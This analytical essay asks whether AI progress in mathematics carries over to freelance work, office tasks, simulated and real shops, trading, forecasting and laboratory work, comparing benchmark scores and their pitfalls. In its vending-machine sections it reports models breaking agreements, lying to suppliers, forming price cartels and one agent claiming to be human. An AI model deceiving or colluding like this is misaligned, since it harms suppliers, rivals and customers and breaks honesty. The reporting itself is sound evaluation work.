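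The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure proves little, because agreement is easy when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They reviewed every case in which evaluators had accepted a model's work, and two of them reassessed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

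The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all the systems, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, with some overlap. One project called for eight minutes of video, but the system produced only eight seconds. The successes were mostly in sound editing, simple images, reports and interactive charts.

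About eight months later, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, calculated when evaluators had graded 218 of the 240 projects. The newer models also had more resources. In the first round, some agents had a limit of one hour, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But the extra resources don't explain the whole improvement, because Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first models and still scored only about 4%.

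Fable 5, the model that Alpöge used for his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, still failed about five out of six freelance projects. This shows that a model can contribute to research mathematics before it can reliably do freelance work such as drawing up plans for an apartment. Gains in formal reasoning may still carry over, since Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 on the projects too.

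### Bankers' folders and office computers

Mercor, which recruits professionals to create data for AI developers, has built several tests called APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%. Mercor's later test for agents, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), was much harder. It placed models in simulated workplaces with files and software and gave them 480 tasks created by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 24.0% of them, and by February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%.

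In one of these tasks, the model has to calculate what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. The folder holds documents about the company and a spreadsheet for the calculation, along with files on other companies and projects. Answers are usually short texts, which another AI model checks against a rubric. These tasks take an expert about two hours, less than the average GDPval task, yet models score far lower on them. Mercor has since tested models on the work of individual professions. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which it built with the finance company Ramp and published in July, compares nine models on accounting work.

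OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. It has 108 professional workflows, which can each involve several programs and imitation websites and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In some workflows, the agent must get information or permission from a simulated user. According to *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), the models in the first published runs saw only screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused most of the failures examined on the first OSWorld. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists different problems for OSWorld 2.0, such as losing track of a requirement or of information found earlier, and failing to check the result.

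The best model in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) fully completed 20.6% of the workflows in June. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the company's new model, but that score includes partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the test has a full-completion score, which counts only workflows with a perfect final result, and a partial-credit score, which averages how much of each workflow the model got right. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each of ten checkpoints in a workflow would average 85% on partial credit but fully complete only 0.85^10, or about 20%, of the workflows. The increase from 20.6% to 72.6% therefore doesn't measure three months' progress. A company that needs a finished expense report would care more about the full-completion score, unless an employee can easily complete what the model leaves undone.

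### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Time for a person | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best first score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | A detailed request and the files it needs | An expert finds the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours on average | A request and a cluttered set of files | An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric | 24.0% | 30% (February 2026) |
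| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | A client's brief and the files it needs | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | A working computer | The final result is completely correct | 20.6% | No comparable score (72.6% with partial credit) |

Task length doesn't fully explain the differences in scores between these tests. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but the tests with the shortest tasks don't have the highest scores. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the Remote Labor Index, where models could finish some digital art or coding projects that take a person many hours but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon like METR's therefore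 wouldn't usefully summarize results on the Remote Labor Index.

The amount of help in the request matters more. OpenAI's researchers rewrote the GDPval requests to less than half their length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a number or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Every APEX-Agents task has some of this difficulty, because the model has to decide which files are relevant. This could explain much of the gap between the two tests. It cannot explain the low scores in the Remote Labor Index, where the files are as tidy as GDPval's.

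On the Remote Labor Index, the main obstacle is probably the type of file the work requires. Most of its freelance projects end in something a client looks at or listens to, such as an animation or a 3D model, while most GDPval tasks consist of research and writing and end in a text, spreadsheet or slide deck. A model can reread its own report for mistakes, but to check an animation it has to open the right program and watch it. Models show a milder form of this weakness on GDPval. Before OpenAI added instructions to inspect every page as an image, over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The instructions removed the squares, reduced the PowerPoint figure to 64% and raised the model's win rate by five points, without changing its ability to reason.

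Whole projects also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose a commission requires 20 files and each has a 95% chance of being acceptable. If the chances are independent, all 20 will be acceptable only 36% of the time. At 99% per file, that rises to 82%. A model that is nearly good enough at each part may therefore complete few projects, and a small improvement in each part could raise its score a lot.

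A client's acceptance isn't clearly a harder test than an expert's preference, because GDPval counts acceptable work as a loss if the professional's version is better. Many of GPT-5's losses were of this kind. The selection of tasks probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so their 15.8% isn't an estimate for all freelance work. Mercor used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. None of the three tests is a random sample of its occupations, so none of the percentages can be read as a share of jobs.

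### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Comparisons between benchmarks always mix differences in standards with differences in tasks. Researchers can separate the two by judging the same work by both a formal and a practical standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this for software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source programs. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In real life, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the program.

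METR recruited four maintainers of three of these programs to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, without being told which patches were human and which were AI. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so strict or inconsistent reviewing partly explains a low approval rate for AI. METR corrected for this by dividing every approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate therefore scores 50%.

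After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Many rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. Others were for errors the tests had missed, such as breaking another part of the program or failing to solve the reported problem.

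The models may still be able to satisfy a maintainer. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the objections and submit a better version. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual checking tools, and the study covers one benchmark and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR's comparison also offers some evidence on whether messiness imposes a constant penalty, as Boaz Barak suspects, or slows progress. Scores from the maintainers were clearly lower than scores on the tests, but the gap may not be widening. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only models that had led the benchmark on release.

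The study followed up an earlier METR comparison of one model on 18 tasks, in which METR's own staff judged the code. The new study is larger and uses real maintainers, but its code changes are much smaller, averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. The gap might well be larger on long changes.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. In its sample, the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

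### Who grades the work, and how tidy it is

OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models that GDPval ranks. It could favour its own products through its choice of tasks or settings without changing any grades. The first results give little sign of this, since outside professionals did the grading and a model from its competitor Anthropic came first. The graders were not told whose work they were grading, but one with a preference could have guessed, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

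Automatic grading creates a greater risk. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 that agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers note that models often favour their own answers. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes an extreme case on OSWorld 2.0, where one model, qwen3.7-plus, did the work, played the simulated user and served as the evaluator's model.

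The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so it must have accepted at least about one in eight of the projects that people rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for comparisons. But to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and today's agents are weak at that kind of computer use.

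Developers who test their own systems can also give them better conditions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) compares its developer's agent system with other models on a test of investment research. The other models ran in a standard setup, while Apodex ran in the developer's own, which could include a team of agents. Customers may buy the whole system, so the comparison has some value, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is better.

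Another objection is that benchmark builders tidy up the tasks. Reviewers judged 89% of the GDPval requests to be well specified. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects with incomplete briefs, along with work that requires teamwork, talking to the client or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. These choices make grading fairer, but they also make the tasks more like formal problems, in which all the information is given and nothing reacts to the solver's actions. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean people delegate more to AI and do more checking, not that AI could take over whole jobs.

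Tidying can also make a task harder. The freelancers could talk to their clients, but the models in the first round of the Remote Labor Index were told not to ask questions. A designer unsure where a door goes would message the client, while the model had to guess. How much this lowered the scores is unknown, though it can hardly explain corrupted files and eight-second videos.

### Training on the work itself

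The most important objection for transfer is that developers can train models directly on tasks like these. A grading rubric can also serve as a reward in training, so anyone who builds a work-sample test has partly built a verifier. Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and model answers, and OpenAI published 220 requests with their files. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that training models to be more thorough would raise their GDPval scores. Developers rarely say which tasks they used in training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a rise in scores comes from training on similar tasks.

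The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects secret, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. But a developer can buy similar projects from freelancers, which is how the index obtained its own. At $41 each, a thousand would cost $41,000, which is very little for a large AI company. A model trained on them might improve greatly at floor plans and product animations, which would raise its score without any contribution from mathematics.

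A company that needs floor plans can use a model that draws them well, however it learned to do so. But if the gains came from direct training on the task, they wouldn't be a reason to expect progress at jobs for which nobody has collected examples.

AI has improved at many kinds of work, which is some evidence that the gains don't come from very narrow training. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI answers to over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. The researchers found that AI improves gradually across most tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. A general ability would produce this pattern, but so would training on text from many professions, or the better instruction-following that almost any further training brings, as Yin and colleagues saw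 in small models.

A developer could learn more by leaving one occupation, such as accounting, out of a model's training tasks and comparing the model's progress in accounting with its progress in the other occupations. If accounting improved just as fast, the gain must have come from something other than training on accounting tasks. Showing whether it came from mathematics would require a comparison with a copy of the model trained without mathematics.

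## Running a business, trading and forecasting

An expert grader can approve a sales quote that no client would accept. Tests in which a model runs a shop, trades or makes forecasts avoid this problem, because the results depend on customers, prices and events rather than on an expert's judgment. But the results also depend on luck, and a short trial may measure little else.

### A simulated vending machine

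Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, created Vending-Bench to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly on a task over a long period (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). In the test, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Each part of the job is very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

Vending-Bench 2 is harder. According to Epoch AI, a run lasts a simulated year, and a model's score is its average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes an agent that starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees. The agent finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries can be late, and payments are final. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model can see only about 69,000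 tokens at once, so it has to rely on notes for anything older.

In a competitive version that Andon Labs published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent that often lost track of its stock would probably not have earned that much, so agents seem to handle long runs better than they did in early 2025.

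Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 achieved this result while breaking 11 agreements with its rivals and lying to suppliers. A real company that fixed prices could face prosecution, and suppliers might stop dealing with it. If a simulation leaves out such consequences, the final balance overstates how well the model would run a business.

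Mathematical skill did not guarantee a good result either. Claude Fable 5, which helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price cartels in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. The cause of a poor result is hard to identify from the final balance alone. *AutoVend* (2026) describes newer business simulations, including a supermarket and several online shops, and evaluation methods that trace gains and losses to particular decisions.

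### A real shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real customers in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be human. Anthropic said it would not hire the agent to run a vending business, but thought better instructions or models could fix most of the failures.

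Unlike someone solving a math problem, the agent running the shop dealt with people who could gain by misleading it, such as customers trying to talk it into a discount. It needed to refuse them, and training a model to be helpful may make that harder.

The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made it profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. The business was still small and had reached $2,649 of its $15,000 third-quarter target.

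IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A rule that a second agent must approve discounts might have helped the old model too. The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had installed seven real machines by that month, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Staff there may enjoy tricking an AI shopkeeper more than most shoppers would. The AI also still relied on people to restock the machines.

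### Why small errors matter in long tasks

A long task, like a commission with many files, can easily fail even if the model rarely makes mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 20 steps, that is about 36% at 95% reliability per step and about 67% at 98%. METR's time horizons reflect the same difficulty.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often have a common cause. If an agent misunderstands its supplier's delivery terms in 5% of runs, gets every order wrong in those runs and makes no mistakes in the others, its average reliability per order is still 95%. But it completes 95% of its 20-order runs, not the 36% given by the formula. Errors can also spread, for example when an agent writes a wrong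 price in its notes and relies on it for weeks.

Recovery from errors matters at least as much. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance of success becomes:

(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

A model that is 95% reliable per step has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. Repairing 60% of its errors raises that chance to 67%, and repairing 90% raises it to about 90%. A model that learned to notice its own mistakes in long proofs could therefore become much better at long office tasks, if the habit carried over. But some errors cannot be repaired, such as an irreversible payment to a dishonest supplier.

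The formula underestimates an agent's chance of running a shop successfully, because most business errors are not fatal. Even an agent that handled 99.9% of messages correctly would have only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 messages without a mistake, but it could still make a profit if most of its mistakes cost little.

### Two weeks of trading

Trading looks like an ideal test because it gives quick, objective feedback in money. In October 2025, the AI research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency without human help in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual contracts, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, on six coins including Bitcoin, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025). Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to find out whether a general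 language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

The first season lasted just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
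| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

These results are very weak evidence of which model is the better trader. Suppose a trader's daily returns average 0.25%, a very high 91% a year on a fixed stake, with a standard deviation of 5%. Over 16 days, the expected gain is 16 × 0.25%, or 4%, but the standard deviation is 5% × √16, or 20%. It would take about 1,600 days, more than four years, for the expected gain to reach twice the standard deviation.

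Looking only at the winner of a contest makes this worse. If six traders with no skill had independent results with that much noise, the luckiest would gain about 25% on average, slightly more than Qwen did. DeepSeek was up by over 35% in the opening days but finished up by 5%.

The losses are a little more informative, since the six accounts together lost about 30% of their money. But the models traded the same coins over the same two weeks, so one market movement could hurt several of them. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

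A second contest in late 2025 produced a different ranking. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that a new version of Grok won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came second, although GPT-5 had finished last in the first season. The ranking may have changed because the models were newer, but a change this large could also occur if the rankings were mostly luck.

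Reports of trading profits can also mislead because winners attract more attention than losers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what AI traders usually earn. Another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000.

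A better-controlled test compares a model's probabilities with market prices on the same events. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the Financial Times did this for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and tried to ensure the AI system had no information about the outcomes. The system did about as well as the market. This is weak evidence of independent skill because, according to its explanations, it relied heavily on trackers based on market prices. The sample was also small, since the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year.

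### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Forecasting contests can cover hundreds of unrelated events, which makes them less noisy than a single trading account. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For example, early in one tournament the British company Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the consensus was about 30%, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). He won, so Mantic's forecast scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36, against 0.49 for the consensus.

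ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The second group, called "market questions", more often requires judgement about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index from 0 to 100. The table gives adjusted Brier scores on market questions, converted back from that index.

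| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| August 2026 | 0.060 | 0.055 |

The April scores come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the August ones from an analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The superforecasters' score got worse although they made no new forecasts, because the adjustment depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen. Only scores from the same date are therefore comparable.

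In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The accuracy of the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was not significantly different from that of superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this does not prove that the two are equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also showed no significant difference, though with lower p-values of about 0.15.

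The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, objects that they worked under time pressure and without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

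### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

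| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, has the latest figures. The remaining gap between the professionals and the bots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

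On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting contest is open to everyone and had hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, laertes, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Mantic, another AI, came second, ahead of every human entrant, and a third AI came fifth. A year earlier, Mantic had made news by finishing eighth of 549, according to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025).

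A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck affects the rankings. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows Mantic in fifth place on 20 August, about two weeks before it finished second. The Hindustan Times article adds that entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over several years. Still, bots have caught up with strong human forecasters in several contests with different questions and rules, which would be hard to explain by luck.

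### Reasoning, search or averaging

Forecasting is an empirical task, so these results are some of the best evidence that AI's progress extends beyond formal domains. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had doubted that language models were suited to forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind partly because they now solve important open problems in mathematics. But good forecasts can also come from sources other than better reasoning.

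A forecasting system can score well by using somebody else's forecast. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own baseline models with and without this price. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were about 0.24 without it, almost as bad as always answering 50%, and about 0.10 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085. Of the 527 forecasters and systems that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the benchmark mostly measures how much a forecaster can improve on the market price.

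Searching for news also matters, but the choice of search provider doesn't seem to. In the spring tournament, eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model with different search setups, and their scores were too close to rank the setups. The best systems do more than run a single search. For example, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, removes old or irrelevant results and has several models make forecasts.

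Metaculus also gave many models the same prompt, which better isolates the model's own contribution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 with a large allowance for reasoning and 6.2 without it, and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at high effort and 6.5 at its ordinary setting. More reasoning may help, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's older o3 scored 8.5, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort, so newer models were not always much better forecasters.

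Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes. If a group's forecasts share an error of size b and each also has an independent error of typical size v, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of:

b² + v²/n

With b and v both at 10 percentage points, the expected squared error is 0.02 for one forecast, 0.011 for ten and 0.0101 for a hundred. After the first few forecasts, almost all the remaining error is shared, and adding weaker forecasters can make the result worse. The tournaments fit this pattern. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

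Combining bots into a team cannot explain the improvement since 2025, because Metaculus also used a team of leading bots in 2025. Developers' work around the model, which can include averaging many runs inside a single bot, may explain part of the improvement. Metaculus's own bots, with their standard prompt, took first and second place in two of the 2025 tournaments, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

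Developers can also train directly on forecasting. LightningRod trained a model on 100,000 past questions, and its chief executive calls predicting the future "inherently verifiable". Gains from such training would support Yudkowsky's prediction about testable tasks, but they wouldn't show that gains in mathematics carry over to forecasting.

General models have improved at forecasting too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, puts models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. This makes it less likely that forecasting ability comes entirely from special training, although developers may also train general models on past forecasting questions.

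The ability has economic value, whatever its source. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. But somebody still has to choose a useful question and state it precisely. Good Judgment said in April that AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data existed when it didn't. In October, Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that the most advanced models could write their own questions. Both companies sell forecasts, and neither claim comes from a controlled test.

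Businesses often need a conditional forecast, such as how sales would change if they raised a price. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, and models at the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this, and they were preparing a new benchmark. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Shops may raise prices because demand is already strong, so higher prices can go with higher sales even if a price rise would drive customers away.

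## Robots and laboratory work

A correct plan for physical work can still fail because a hand slips, a camera misreads a surface or two chemicals react unexpectedly. Better reasoning can improve the plan, but a person or machine must still be able to carry it out. Researchers have tested this by giving beginners in a laboratory access to AI and by using language models to control robots.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

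*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants received goals but no instructions or teaching, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

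The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the other group (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence either way, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

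The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%, which is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a success rate more than twice as high. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is about 86%. A tenfold gain is very unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 AI models.

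Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 comparisons are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

The result surprised many experts. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted in a companion survey that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They had reason for optimism because AI had done well on written tests. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, leading experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. These scores come from separate studies, but they suggest that beginners can fail to use much of a model's ability when they have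 to ask the questions and judge the answers.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how an experienced person handles the equipment.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, found that bad advice mattered too. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the choice of materials and method for one of the tasks, a step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, but some of them had also requested several wrong ones. According to the notebooks,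 only 29 used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Even 41% may be too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so lack of laboratory practice remained a serious obstacle. But many others never had a workable plan, and better reasoning could have given them one. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

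Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. There are no results yet from a comparable trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, mentions laboratory trials of more capable models but says these trials are at an early stage.

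### Choosing an experiment and running it by robot

Professional scientists already have the manual skills that beginners lack, so a model could help them more by deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. For each decision, an agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have trouble judging what matters. However, the criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decision, and another experiment might sometimes have been just as good.

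The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* (2026) that in October 2026 Google and the company Molecule.one connected the model Gemini 4 Argon to a robot laboratory and asked it to propose a useful new chemical reaction. The model produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. The robots then ran 384 experiments, almost all of which failed because two of the starting materials reacted badly with each other, a problem that neither the chemists nor the model had predicted.

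Human chemists found the cause of the failure, and the AI planned a new round without the troublesome materials. In that round 37 of 96 experiments worked, and in the final round six of seven did. The system recovered because it could try many things at once and learn from the failures. That is closer to how models practise mathematics than most laboratory work is. Human chemists also adjusted the first plan and ran some of the confirming experiments. Molecule.one had built the laboratory around AI from the start. Its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that automating one step in an ordinary laboratory just creates a bottleneck at another.

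### Passing the butter

Developers of advanced robots often divide the work between a language model, which makes the plan, and a second AI model, which turns each step into movements of the joints and grippers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tested only the planning. It used a wheeled robot so simple that it didn't need the second model. The language model's task was to deliver butter, and it could drive the robot to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people.

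Six models tried each of six tasks five times. Three people then operated the same robot remotely with the same tools, without having seen the building's layout.

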